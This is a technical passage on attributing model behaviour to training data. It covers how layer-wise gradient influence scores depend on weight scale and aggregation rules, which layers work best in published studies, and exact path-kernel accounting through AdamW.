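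Normalisation layers make a layer's score depend on the scale of its weights. They rescale activations to a standard size, so the weights just before them can be scaled up or down without affecting the output. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that multiplying such weights by $\alpha$ divides their gradient by $\alpha$. (With layer normalisation, the usual kind in Transformers, the whole matrix must be scaled by the same factor.) Doubling the weights therefore cuts the layer's score to a quarter without changing the other layers' scores. If the layer had half of the total, its share drops to 20%.

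The size of these weights depends heavily on the training settings. Gradient steps are perpendicular to the weights, so with a fixed learning rate and no weight decay the weights keep growing, as *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) explains. Weight decay counteracts this growth. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) trained a network with normalisation after its two hidden layers but not after its output layer, using four strengths of weight decay. The hidden layers' weights shrank far more than the output layer's. This shrinkage raises the hidden layers' scores relative to the output layer's, by an amount that depends on the weight decay and the length of training.

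Lin attributes the huge differences in kernel size between layers of the modular-addition Transformer to its lack of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation might have reduced those differences, but the scores would still have depended on the scale of the weights.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table shows the output layer's share for $A$ under five scoring methods. Only the last method gives the same share for all three networks.

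| Scoring method | Original | $W$ doubled, $v$ halved | $W$ halved, $v$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 67% | 97% | 11% |
| Dot product divided by the layer's parameter count | 80% | 98% | 20% |
| Equal steps for all weights with a nonzero gradient | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Block-diagonal influence with damping of 1 | 55% | 74% | 36% |
| Dot product times the squared length of the layer's weights | 44% | 44% | 44% |

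Dividing a layer's score by its parameter count gives its influence per weight. This is useful for deciding which layers to store or fine-tune with limited resources, but it makes a large matrix look unimportant even if training it would change the output most. It also doesn't correct for scale, since rescaling doesn't change the number of parameters.

The equal-step row imitates the first step of Adam, which moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. The optimiser's own step sizes are the right choice for predicting what training would do. The result still depends on scale, because real training does too. Calculating these step sizes requires the optimiser's saved averages, which developers often don't publish with a model, and accounting exactly for a whole training run requires a path kernel.

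Without damping, an influence function wouldn't depend on the scale, because rescaling changes the inverse Hessian by exactly the factors that cancel the change in the gradients. But rescaling also moves the weights without changing the loss, so at a minimum of the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Damping makes it invertible but brings back some of the dependence on scale. Setting the damping in proportion to each layer's average curvature, as Grosse and colleagues did, protects against rescaling a whole layer.

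The last row measures steps relative to the size of the weights. This is well justified for normalised layers, because *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* shows that the course of learning depends only on the ratio of the step to the weights. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same idea to define an effective learning rate. For other layers, the row corresponds to a training run in which layers with larger weights get higher learning rates, which is probably not how the model was trained.

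It also fails when we rescale a single hidden unit, which changes the share to 33%. Multiplying each parameter's term by the parameter's squared value avoids this. This resembles Path-SGD, an optimiser that, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), gives larger weights proportionally larger updates so that training doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled. In the worked example, both layers then score 4 for $A$ and 1 for $B$ in every network. But weights that are zero no longer count, and one of them contributed half of the first layer's original score for $A$.

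Another approach is to convert the network to a standard form before scoring it. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that rescales any ReLU network so that each hidden unit's incoming weights have length 1 (or are all zero). For the worked example, this produces $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, and the output layer's share for $A$ is 17%. If we set the length of the outgoing weights to 1 instead, we get the original network back and the share is 67%. A standard form makes results reproducible, but the choice of form determines which layer gets the larger share.

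### Cosines and ranks

The cosine similarity of two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Rescaling a whole layer changes both by the same factor, so the cosine stays the same. In the worked example, the output layer's cosine with $T$ is 0.89 for $A$ and 0.45 for $B$, and the first layer's is 0.71 for both. These values hold for the first three networks in the table of rescaled networks.

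Cosines for individual layers cannot be treated as shares of a total, because they do not add up to the cosine of the complete gradients. For $A$, the two layer cosines sum to 1.60, while the complete gradients have a cosine of 0.82. Cosines also discard the size of the effect. A layer whose gradients are a million times smaller than another's can have the higher cosine, although training it would hardly change the output.

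Cosines aren't fully comparable between layers either, because random examples can have much more similar gradients in one layer than in another. This happened in the news classifier that Yeh and colleagues trained. To interpret a cosine, readers need the average cosine between random pairs of examples in the same layer.

Ranking the training examples within each layer makes layers comparable, because ranks don't depend on a layer's typical values. Ranks suit retrieval, and some tracing methods combine the layers' rankings by voting. However, ranks don't show whether the top example's score is slightly higher than the next or a thousand times higher, and even a layer whose scores are all noise has a top example.

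Rescaling individual hidden units can change the results of both methods. With $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, the output layer's cosine is 0.71 for both examples, $A$ and $B$.

### Gradient energy at the readout

Published layer profiles often report the size of the gradients alone. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, did this for two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, with 14 million to 32 billion parameters. They computed the *gradient energy* of each component $c$ (the embedding, each Transformer layer and the unembedding, which they call the readout or LM head):

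$$E_c = \frac{\|\nabla_{W_c} \ell\|^2}{\sum_{c'} \|\nabla_{W_{c'}} \ell\|^2}.$$

This is the layer share of an example's influence on itself, computed from loss gradients.

On ordinary web text, the energy peaked sharply at the unembedding, and the peak grew with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the unembedding had 27.8 times the energy of the average Transformer layer. But large models have dozens of layers, so most of the energy is still outside the unembedding. Ran and colleagues put the unembedding's typical share in these models at about 30%.

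They explain the trend with a lower bound on this ratio:

$$\frac{C_h}{C_x} \cdot \frac{L(1 - \kappa^2)}{\|W\|^2\,(1 - \kappa^{2L})}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C_h$ and $C_x$ are upper bounds on the squared length of the activations, and $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the unembedding can stretch a vector. The constant $\kappa$ is below 1 and describes how quickly the backward signal shrinks on its way to earlier layers. The growth with depth depends on this assumed shrinkage, because the fraction $L(1 - \kappa^2)/(1 - \kappa^{2L})$ approaches 1 at any depth as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

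The ratio also depends on the scale of $W$, because its denominator contains $\|W\|^2$. Many language models multiply the activations by learned factors just before the unembedding. In such a model, we could divide those factors by 5 and multiply the unembedding by 5 without changing any prediction, but a ratio of 27.8 would fall to 1.1.

The energy profile also barely changed when Ran and colleagues fine-tuned the models. One of their three datasets was designed to plant a trigger word, "howdy!", which appeared in 438 of 5,000 texts. They reasonably take the stability as a reason to use the same layer before and after fine-tuning. But it is a problem for attribution, because a profile that looks the same before and after a model learns a behaviour can't show where the model learned it.

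Ran and colleagues warn that high energy doesn't guarantee useful retrieval, which depends on how similar the gradients of different examples are. If every example had the same large gradient in a layer, the layer couldn't be used to tell them apart. To look for such differences, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of 1,000 tokens and measured how much it varied at each layer. The variance fell through the middle layers and rose again near the end.

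This supports using the final activations, but a one-layer score also depends on the backward signals, which the measurement leaves out. The U shape also doesn't reliably show which layer is best. When Ran and colleagues searched for the "howdy!" texts using only the cosine similarity of activations, layer 1 worked best in both Pythia models they tried.

A retraining experiment supports the warning about energy. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned a billion-parameter Pythia model on 128 random halves of a dataset, three times each, and measured how well different scores predicted the results (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering). TrackStar, an earlier gradient-based tracing method, reached 0.178 with the whole model but only 0.053 with the unembedding alone. The cosine similarity of the final activations reached 0.146.

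The paper's own method, RISE, reached 0.204 even though it uses only quantities available at the readout. For each token, it compares the final activations and the prediction errors, scales each to unit length, and uses the unembedding's weights to treat errors on related words as similar. The readout therefore holds useful information, but the plain gradient dot product extracts it poorly.

Scaling gradients to unit length doesn't always improve results, though. In a separate test, Ran and colleagues added it to TrackStar and measured how well the top five results matched the right category, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose from 0.955 to 0.987 for finding medical texts among financial ones, but fell from 0.652 to 0.451 for finding the "howdy!" texts and from 0.527 to 0.480 for finding well-written texts among junk. The length of a gradient evidently carries useful information in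 some tasks and makes results worse in others.

### What to report

Since every method discards something, a comparison between layers should include three profiles:

- the raw dot products for all layers, with their total;
- the cosine similarities for the same pairs, next to each layer's average for random pairs;
- the rank of each training example of interest among all the candidates, layer by layer.

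The write-up should then report whether the conclusion holds for raw scores, cosines and ranks. If a peak appears only in the raw scores, it probably reflects the size of the gradients, as it does at the readout. If it appears only in the cosines or ranks, the layer may distinguish the examples well, but training it may have little effect on the output.

The profiles can agree and still be affected by scale. In the original worked example, $A$ scores higher than $B$ at the output layer by dot product, cosine and rank, but rescaling one hidden unit reverses all three. Where the architecture allows it, the direct check is to rescale some units or matrices without changing the network's function, then recompute the profiles. A conclusion that changes may still be true of how this particular network would train, and the write-up should limit the claim to that.

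## Choosing a layer for tracing training data

Someone who only wants to find the training examples behind a behaviour can use a single layer without dividing the credit among layers, provided its scores rank the right examples highest. They can then discard the gradients of all the others. Published comparisons disagree about which layer to use. One recommends the first, others recommend the middle, and one finds that the last layer loses most of the useful information. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used the scores for different tasks.

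Keeping the gradients of only one layer mainly saves storage. For Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 similar layers, they take up roughly a thirtieth of the space. The saving in computation depends on the layer's position, because the backward pass has to run from the output down to that layer. The last layer needs almost none of the backward pass, a middle layer about half, and the embedding all of it. The last layer became the usual choice for large models because it needs the least computation.

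### The last layer against the whole network

Park and colleagues tested the last layer when they introduced TRAK in 2023. Their measure of success, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), asks whether influence scores predict what happens when we retrain on different data. For one test example, the calculation is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each.
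2. Record each model's output on the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

Suppose three training photographs have scores of 3, 1 and −2 for a test photograph. The prediction is 4 for a subset with the first two and −1 for a subset with the last two, so the first subset should give the higher output. The LDS averages the correlation over many test examples.

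TRAK treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. It multiplies the gradients by an inverse matrix, much as an influence function does, and averages the results over several trained networks. The comparison used CIFAR-10, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and QNLI, where a language model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | LDS with full gradients | LDS with the last layer only |
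|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.195 |

The last layer kept between 29% and 38% of the full score, which was still better than the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison. The proportion lost was larger with ten classes than with two, so Park and colleagues suspect that the gap will widen on more complex tasks. However, the absolute gap was smallest with ten classes, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

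These scores come from ensembles of 100 networks. With a single network, the last layer's correlation was 0.006. Full gradients from a single network reached 0.096 on the two-class task, which is still low.

Some other shortcuts can lower the LDS more than dropping layers does, while others can lower it less. Without the inverse matrix, the full-gradient LDS on the two-class task fell from 0.499 to 0.056, well below what the last layer achieved with the matrix. On the ten-class task, networks trained for only five epochs (passes through the data) gave 0.204 with full gradients, more than the last layer's 0.120. The settings differed slightly between these tests, but the results suggest trying shorter training before dropping layers.

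The comparison included only the last layer and the whole network, so it can't tell us how a middle layer would have done.

### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues had argued for the other end of the network in 2022. Besides finding that examples have more similar gradients in later layers, they pointed to a *cancellation effect*. Training examples often push a weight in opposite directions, so the weight hardly moves even though each example has a large gradient for it. A score computed from such weights gives many examples large influences that contradict one another. Yeh and colleagues measured the effect for a set of weights $W$ as

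$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_z |\nabla_W \ell(z)|}{|\Delta W|},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on example $z$ and $\Delta W$ is the total change in the weights. Leaving out the learning rate, $C$ is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and grows without limit as they cancel.

Suppose the small network $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$ has $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$. Its training inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and its output is too low by 1 for the first and too high by 1 for the second. The output layer's gradients are $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, with lengths 2 and 2.24. Their sum is $(0, 1)$, which has length 1, so $C$ is $(2 + 2.24)/1 \approx 4.2$. For the first layer, $C$ is 2.4. The output layer has more cancellation because $W$ doubles the first coordinate, which is the same in both inputs.

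Yeh and colleagues applied TracIn to the word embeddings for this reason. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each training text. To test the scores, they took one test example at a time, deleted the training examples with the strongest influence on it, retrained the model, and measured how much the prediction changed. On three text-classification tasks, deletions chosen with the word embeddings changed predictions more than deletions chosen with the last layer.

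Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested whether low cancellation identifies useful layers in newer models. The embeddings had the least cancellation. In Mistral 7B, the cancellation score $C$ averaged 3.5 for the embeddings, about 16 to 18 for the attention layers and 20.5 for the classification head, the small final layer that produces the answer. But when they used each group of layers to clean the training data, $C$ had almost no relation to the resulting accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.3 and 0.3.

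Llama-3.2 1B is the clearest example of the problem. Its classification head had a $C$ of 3.1, nearly as low as the embeddings' 2.9, while its first four attention layers had a $C$ of 8.4. Yet the head was the worst layer for finding bad labels, and those attention layers were among the best.

The small network shows how cancellation can be harmless. Suppose the training set contains the input $A = (1, 0)$ twice, once with the correct target 3 and once with the wrong target 1. The output is 2, so the two copies have exactly opposite gradients and $C$ is infinite in both layers. The validation input $T = (1, 1)$ has output 3 and target 4. When both copies are scored against $T$ in the output layer, their opposite gradients give the correct copy a score of 4 and the wrong copy a score of −4, which reveals the wrong label.

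Vitel and Chhabra state a more general counterexample as a theorem: adding weights with high cancellation to a score can widen the gap between a mislabelled and a clean example. Take one weight with gradients of −1 for the mislabelled example and 3 for the clean one, so $C$ is 2. Take a second weight with gradients of −5 and 5, so $C$ is infinite. If the validation gradient for the first weight is 1, that weight alone gives scores of −1 and 3, a gap of 4. The effect of adding the second weight depends on its validation gradient:

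| Validation gradient for the second weight | Mislabelled example's score | Clean example's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 8 | 14 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

The theorem shows that the gap can widen, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that it can also shrink. Their definition of the gap ignores its sign, so the last row would count as an improvement even though the mislabelled example now looks more helpful than the clean one. The theorem therefore shows that high-cancellation weights don't always do harm, but not that they usually help. The weak correlations are the better reason to distrust $C$ as a guide.

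### Mislabelled examples in four language models

In their main experiment, Vitel and Chhabra tested which layers are best for cleaning a training set. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, with up to 4,500 training examples per task. For each task, they flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned the model, and scored every training example against 500 validation examples. They then removed the 30% with the lowest scores, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and measured its accuracy on new examples. They repeated the whole procedure with 10 random seeds.

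They compared three scores: the dot product from one checkpoint (their version of TracIn), the cosine similarity, and DataInf, an approximation of the influence function that takes little compute and treats each layer's curvature separately. They grouped the layers into the embeddings, four equal blocks of attention layers, and the classification head. They trained LoRA adapters on the query and value projections.

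The table lists the combinations that did best when the scores were averaged. A combination's win rate is the share of comparisons it won against other combinations on the same task and seed.

| Model | Attention layers | Best combinations (numbering starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) | 24 | DataInf on layers 18–23 (win rate 0.70) |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | DataInf on layers 4–7 (0.64), level with random removal |
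| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | Cosine on layers 7–13, DataInf on layers 0–13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | DataInf on layers 8–15 (0.71) and 0–7 (0.69) |

On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst, which was usually the classification head. The results only partly supported the recommendation to use the embeddings. They were the best layer for TracIn in RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, but DataInf on late attention layers performed best far more often.

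No combination in this comparison beat random removal on Llama-3.2 1B, although there was room for improvement. On QNLI, the model reached 83.8% when the researchers removed all the examples with flipped labels and some clean ones, against 76.7% with random removal. The scores failed because many of the mislabelled examples were at the top of the ranking, among those rated most helpful.

### Combining scores from many examples and layers

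With 500 validation examples and several layers, each training example has thousands of scores, and the researcher needs to combine them into one number. Researchers usually average them, but one enormous score can then outweigh hundreds of small ones, and large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives that ignore the size of the scores. Both treat each pair of a validation example and a layer as a voter and exclude validation examples that the model gets wrong.

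- *Rank aggregation*: each voter gives a training example one point for every other training example that scores lower. The examples with the fewest points go.
- *Vote aggregation*: each voter gives $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring training example, $k - 1$ to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes go.

Three voters score three clean examples, P, Q and R, and one mislabelled example, N. The third voter's scores are on a much larger scale.

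| Training example | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average | Rank points | Votes ($k = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 20 | 8.3 | 7 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5.0 | 6 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | −30 | −9.3 | 2 | 1 |
| N | −1 | −1 | 40 | 12.7 | 3 | 2 |

If we can remove only one example, averaging removes R and makes N appear the most helpful. Rank aggregation also removes R, but only by one point, because one voter's high ranking of N offsets two low ones. Voting removes N because it counts only how often an example is ranked last.

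On Mistral 7B, this choice mattered as much as which layer was used. The table shows the accuracy after filtering with TracIn on QNLI and QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Layers used for the score | QNLI, average | QNLI, vote | QQP, average | QQP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 79.4% | 82.2% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| 0–7 | 80.4% | 83.5% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 8–15 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
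| 16–23 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| 24–31 | 73.0% | 83.3% | 70.7% | 75.3% |
| Classification head | 71.0% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| All layers | 72.1% | 84.4% | 71.0% | 77.3% |

Random removal gave 76.9% on QNLI and 76.3% on QQP. With averaging, the later layers did worse than random on both tasks. With voting, the layers performed almost equally on QNLI, but the early layers still did better on QQP. Averaging over all layers gave almost the same result as using the head alone, probably because gradients tend to be largest near the output and so dominate the sum.

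In the overall ranking of methods on Mistral 7B, switching from averaging to voting moved TracIn on the classification head from rank 12 to rank 1. Eleven combinations share first place, all of them with voting, so the change in rank slightly overstates the improvement. The head's win rate rose from 0.27 to 0.75, while the best combination, DataInf on layers 0–7 with voting, reached 0.84.

Leaving out the wrongly predicted validation examples doesn't explain the improvement, because rank aggregation also leaves them out and raised the head's accuracy on QNLI only from 71.0% to 72.3%.

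Voting isn't always better. It usually made cosine scores worse on Mistral 7B, and on a sentiment task it cut the accuracy for layers 8–15 from 88.9% to 76.4%. The best number of votes also varies. In a test on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn and DataInf found the most flipped labels with $k$ between 10 and 50, while cosine scores did better with larger $k$.

Voting did help somewhat on Llama-3.2 1B. Vitel and Chhabra retested that model using scores from the B matrix of the value projection's LoRA adapter in layers 8 and 9. Cosine scores with voting then beat random removal, with p-values of 0.0085 and 0.0072. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they had picked these layers for being the best at finding the flipped labels and then tried 18 combinations of layer, score and aggregation.

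### Layers that ignore wording

A good layer for choosing training data should also lead to similar selections when the validation examples are reworded. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote each set of validation examples in five ways, keeping the content but changing the instructions or layout, and selected the top 5% of about 330,000 training examples for each version. With LESS, an established method that uses gradients from the whole network, the five selections for LLaMA-2-7B overlapped by only 48% on average. (Overlap is the number of examples that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.) The overlap was 23% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

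Their method looks for a layer with large updates that change little between wordings. For each layer $l$, they compute the average length $\mu_l$ of the update that the Adam optimiser would make, and the spread $\sigma_l$ of the updates across the five wordings. They standardise both across layers and choose the layer with the highest

$$S_l = \hat{\mu}_l - 0.7\,\hat{\sigma}_l.$$

A layer with a standardised length of 1.5 and a spread of 1 scores 0.8, so it ranks below a layer with a length of 1 and an average spread (0 on this scale). The formula measures the spread in absolute terms, so a layer can look stable simply because its updates are small.

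The chosen layers were in the middle for every task: between 12 and 16 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B, and between 18 and 23 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B-Base. The full method then combines the ranking by gradient similarity at that layer, $R_{\text{grad}}$, with a ranking by similarity of meaning, $R_{\text{sem}}$, which comes from a separate text-embedding model:

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{60 + R_{\text{grad}}} + \frac{\beta}{60 + R_{\text{sem}}}.$$

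The weight $\beta$ is smaller when gradients differ much more between examples than between wordings of the same example. It also shrinks when the texts closest in meaning are already very similar to the validation examples, to keep the selection varied.

The gradient ranking alone raised the average overlap to 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and to 47% for Qwen3-4B-Base, where LESS had reached 40%. Benchmark scores after fine-tuning on the selected data improved much less. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 47.2% over five benchmarks, against 46.4% with LESS and 45.7% with random selection, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.3 percentage points higher than with LESS.

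The steadier selections can't be attributed entirely to using a single layer, because LESS used four checkpoints and the new method used only one. The difference in checkpoints also explains the time saved. Computing the gradients took 20 hours with one checkpoint and one layer, and 70 hours with four checkpoints and all layers, or 17.5 hours per checkpoint. Using one layer therefore saved no time per checkpoint.

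Direct evidence that the formula finds the best layer comes from only one model and one benchmark. Gu and colleagues tried every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and retrained the model on the data selected using each layer. The formula's value peaked around layer 15, within the range where the retrained models did well. Averaging the similarities from the best three or five layers raised the average score across the five benchmarks by at most 0.22 percentage points, so finding the exact best layer seems to matter little.

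They also chose the factor 0.7 using TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark that is one of their five tests. LLaMA-2-7B scored 56.2 on TyDiQA at 0.7, but only 54.3 at 0.1 or 0.4, slightly below LESS's 54.7.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Test of success | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Change in one prediction after deleting its most influential examples | Word embeddings, compared with the last layer |
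| Park and colleagues | Predicting outputs after retraining on random subsets | Whole network, compared with the last layer |
| Vitel and Chhabra | Accuracy after removing the lowest-scoring 30% | Early and middle layers in the larger models, late layers in the smallest |
| Gu and colleagues | Stability under rewording, and accuracy after training on the top 5% | Middle layers |

The tests use different parts of the ranking. The LDS adds up the scores of random halves or other large subsets, so thousands of middling scores affect the result. A filter for bad labels depends only on which examples fall in the bottom 30%, and data selection depends only on the top 5%. Scores from one layer can therefore separate the extremes well but order the examples between them badly.

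The deletion tests and the LDS also score one test example at a time instead of averaging over a whole validation set, so one example with huge gradients can't outweigh the rest. This may partly explain why the embeddings' advantage over the last layer looked like a fixed property of the layers in 2022, but disappeared for Mistral 7B on QNLI when the researchers voted instead of averaging.

The best layer also depends on the kind of example someone wants to find. With averaged scores, layers 0–15 were best for finding wrong labels in Mistral 7B. In a second experiment, Vitel and Chhabra used sets of instructions about grammar and mathematics to test whether scores from Mistral 7B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B ranked training instructions of the same kind as the test instruction near the top. Early layers did poorly on this task, and the best results generally came from layers closer to the output, around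 layers 20 to 24.

The effect of model size is harder to judge because the four models also differ in many other ways. The best layers for finding wrong labels were late in RoBERTa-Large and earlier in the three bigger models. Size could explain this, but so could the fact that RoBERTa-Large reads text in both directions, while the others see only the preceding words.

### A good search layer need not hold the behaviour

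The embeddings in the label-noise experiments show most clearly why these results shouldn't be used to infer where the model stores what it learned. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings during fine-tuning and computed their gradients only for the scores, so these weights can't have stored any of the flipped labels. With TracIn and voting on Mistral 7B, filtering by the embeddings' scores still raised accuracy on QNLI to 82.2%, compared with 76.9% for random removal. The information about the wrong labels reached the embeddings' gradients through backpropagation.

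The classification head's move from rank 12 to rank 1 also shows that these rankings don't reliably locate a behaviour in the network. The model and its gradients were the same in both rankings. Only the rule for combining the scores changed, and where a behaviour sits in the network can't depend on that rule.

### Choosing a layer with planted label noise

No layer is best for every model and purpose, so a small trial is worth running before scoring a large dataset. If we plant errors in the training data, we know which examples a good score should find. Vitel and Chhabra call the share of planted errors among the lowest-scoring examples the *noise detection rate*. The following procedure uses this rate to choose a layer, then checks the choice on examples that weren't used to make it.

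1. Take a few thousand training examples whose labels are reliable, flip 20% of the labels at random and keep a list of the changes. With 4,500 examples, this makes 900 errors.
2. Fine-tune the model on this set and save the checkpoint with the lowest loss on clean validation examples.
3. Score every training example against the validation examples, separately for each weight matrix in each layer. Include the adapter matrices on the value projections, because their B matrices found the most flipped labels in all four models.
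4. Combine the scores over the validation examples by averaging, by rank and by vote.
5. Split the training examples into two halves. On the first half, compute the noise detection rate in the bottom 30% for every combination of matrix, score and aggregation rule. A useless score would find about 30% of the errors.
6. Take the best few combinations and compute their rates on the second half.
7. Remove the bottom 30% of the full set according to each of these combinations, fine-tune again, and compare the accuracy with random removal and with a score from all layers. Repeat this with several seeds.

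Step 6 is necessary because there are many combinations. With 32 layers, four adapter matrices per layer, three scores and three aggregation rules, there are 1,152. If they were all useless and independent of one another, the best would still find about 36% of the errors in the first half by luck, but only about 30% in the second half.

Step 7 takes a lot of compute, but the noise detection rate can only partly replace it. For averaged scores, the correlation between this rate and the final accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, the correlation reached 0.8 to 0.9 on Mistral 7B for every score except the cosine, but no more than 0.6 on Llama-3.2 1B. If none of the candidates beats random removal, as happened at first with Llama, it makes sense to use a different method.

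Planted errors should resemble the errors that the real search is meant to find. Randomly flipped labels imitate careless labelling, but not the mistakes of an annotator who consistently misunderstands one category. If the goal is to find texts that taught the model a skill, it is better to plant a few dozen known examples of that skill and see which layer ranks them highest. For language models, repeating the search with reworded validation examples also helps, because it shows how much each layer's top results depend on phrasing.

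## Adding up a layer's contribution over training

Different training runs can end at exactly the same weights, so no score from the final weights alone can show which layer's updates produced a behaviour. Take the network $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$ with $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, which outputs 3 for $T = (1, 1)$. Gradient descent on the inputs $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, with targets 2 and 1, can reach these weights in at least two ways:

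- Freeze $W$ at $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and train $v$ from $(0, 0)$.
- Freeze $v$ at $(1, 1)$ and train $W$ from the rows $(1, -½)$ and $(-1, ½)$.

Either way, the output for $T$ rises from 0 to 3 entirely through the layer we train, but the one-layer scores at the final weights are the same. A path kernel distinguishes the two histories because it uses the weights recorded during training to divide the change in the output among the layers.

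### From one step to the whole run

Let $\theta_s$ be the weights before step $s$ and $\theta_{s+1}$ the weights after it. Draw a straight line between them, $\theta_s(t) = \theta_s + t(\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the output on $x$ changes over the step by

$$f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x) - f_{\theta_s}(x) = \bar g_s(x) \cdot (\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s), \qquad \bar g_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\, dt.$$

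The vector $\bar g_s(x)$ is the average gradient along the line. The one-step formula for the gradient kernel uses the gradient at the start of the step, so it is accurate only for small steps. With the average gradient, the equation holds for a step of any size.

Next, substitute the optimiser's update for $\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s$. In plain gradient descent, this is $-\eta$ times the sum of the training examples' loss gradients at $\theta_s$. The dot product then splits by layer as before, and adding up all the steps gives

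$$f_{\theta_N}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) = \sum_l C_l(x), \qquad C_l(x) = -\eta \sum_s \sum_k \bar g_s^{(l)}(x) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_l} L(z_k; \theta_s).$$

$C_l(x)$ is layer $l$'s contribution over the whole training run. Restricting the sum to one training example $z_k$ gives that example's contribution through the layer.

For instance, one step on $A$ with target 3, starting from the original small network, changes $v$ to $(3, 1)$ and adds 1 to both weights in the first column of $W$, so the output for $T$ rises from 3 to 11. The step uses a learning rate of 1, which is far too high for real training but gives whole numbers. The gradients at the start of the step give an estimated rise of only $4 + 2 = 6$. The average gradients give 5 for the output layer and 3 for the first layer, which add up to the true rise of 8.

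The extra 2 arises because both layers change at once. The straight line gives half of it to each layer, but this split is a convention. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that other paths between the same two sets of weights are equally valid.

| Path from the old weights to the new | Output layer | First layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
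| Straight line | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Output layer changes first | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First layer changes first | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The choice of path matters less when the steps are small. At a learning rate of 0.1, the total rise is 0.62, and the output layer contributes between 0.40 and 0.42 on all three paths.

### From gradient descent to AdamW

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) introduced the path kernel for infinitely small steps. With such steps, a trained network's output is its initial output plus a weighted sum of path kernels, one for each training example. Domingos expected the formula to be a good approximation in practice because learning rates have to be small, for example 0.001.

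Measurements suggest that ordinary training steps are too large for the gradient at the start of a step to predict the change in loss accurately. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) divided the change in training loss among a network's parameters, step by step, for several image classifiers. When they used only the gradient at the start of each step, the sum overestimated the fall in loss by 75% to 4,250% in nine training setups. Including gradients from the middle and end of each step, and from more points where necessary, brought the error below 0.3%. TracIn also uses only the gradient at the start of a step, so its totals can have the same kind of error.

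Bell and colleagues made the path kernel exact for finite steps. They held each training gradient fixed during a step, because the optimiser computes it only once, and averaged the test gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after the step. For a network that classified handwritten digits, one point per line wasn't enough to reproduce the predictions, so they used 200.

In *ExPLAIND*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Eichin, Du and colleagues extend the derivation to gradient descent with momentum and to AdamW. For AdamW, the update to substitute is

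$$\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s = -\sum_{i \le s} \alpha_{s,i}\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i)}{q_s} - \alpha_s \lambda\, \theta_s, \qquad \alpha_{s,i} = \alpha_s\, \frac{(1 - \beta)\,\beta^{s-i}}{1 - \beta^{s+1}}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on the batch at step $i$, $\alpha_s$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ sets the momentum and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. The vector $q_s$ holds the recent gradient size for each parameter, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. The division is entry by entry.

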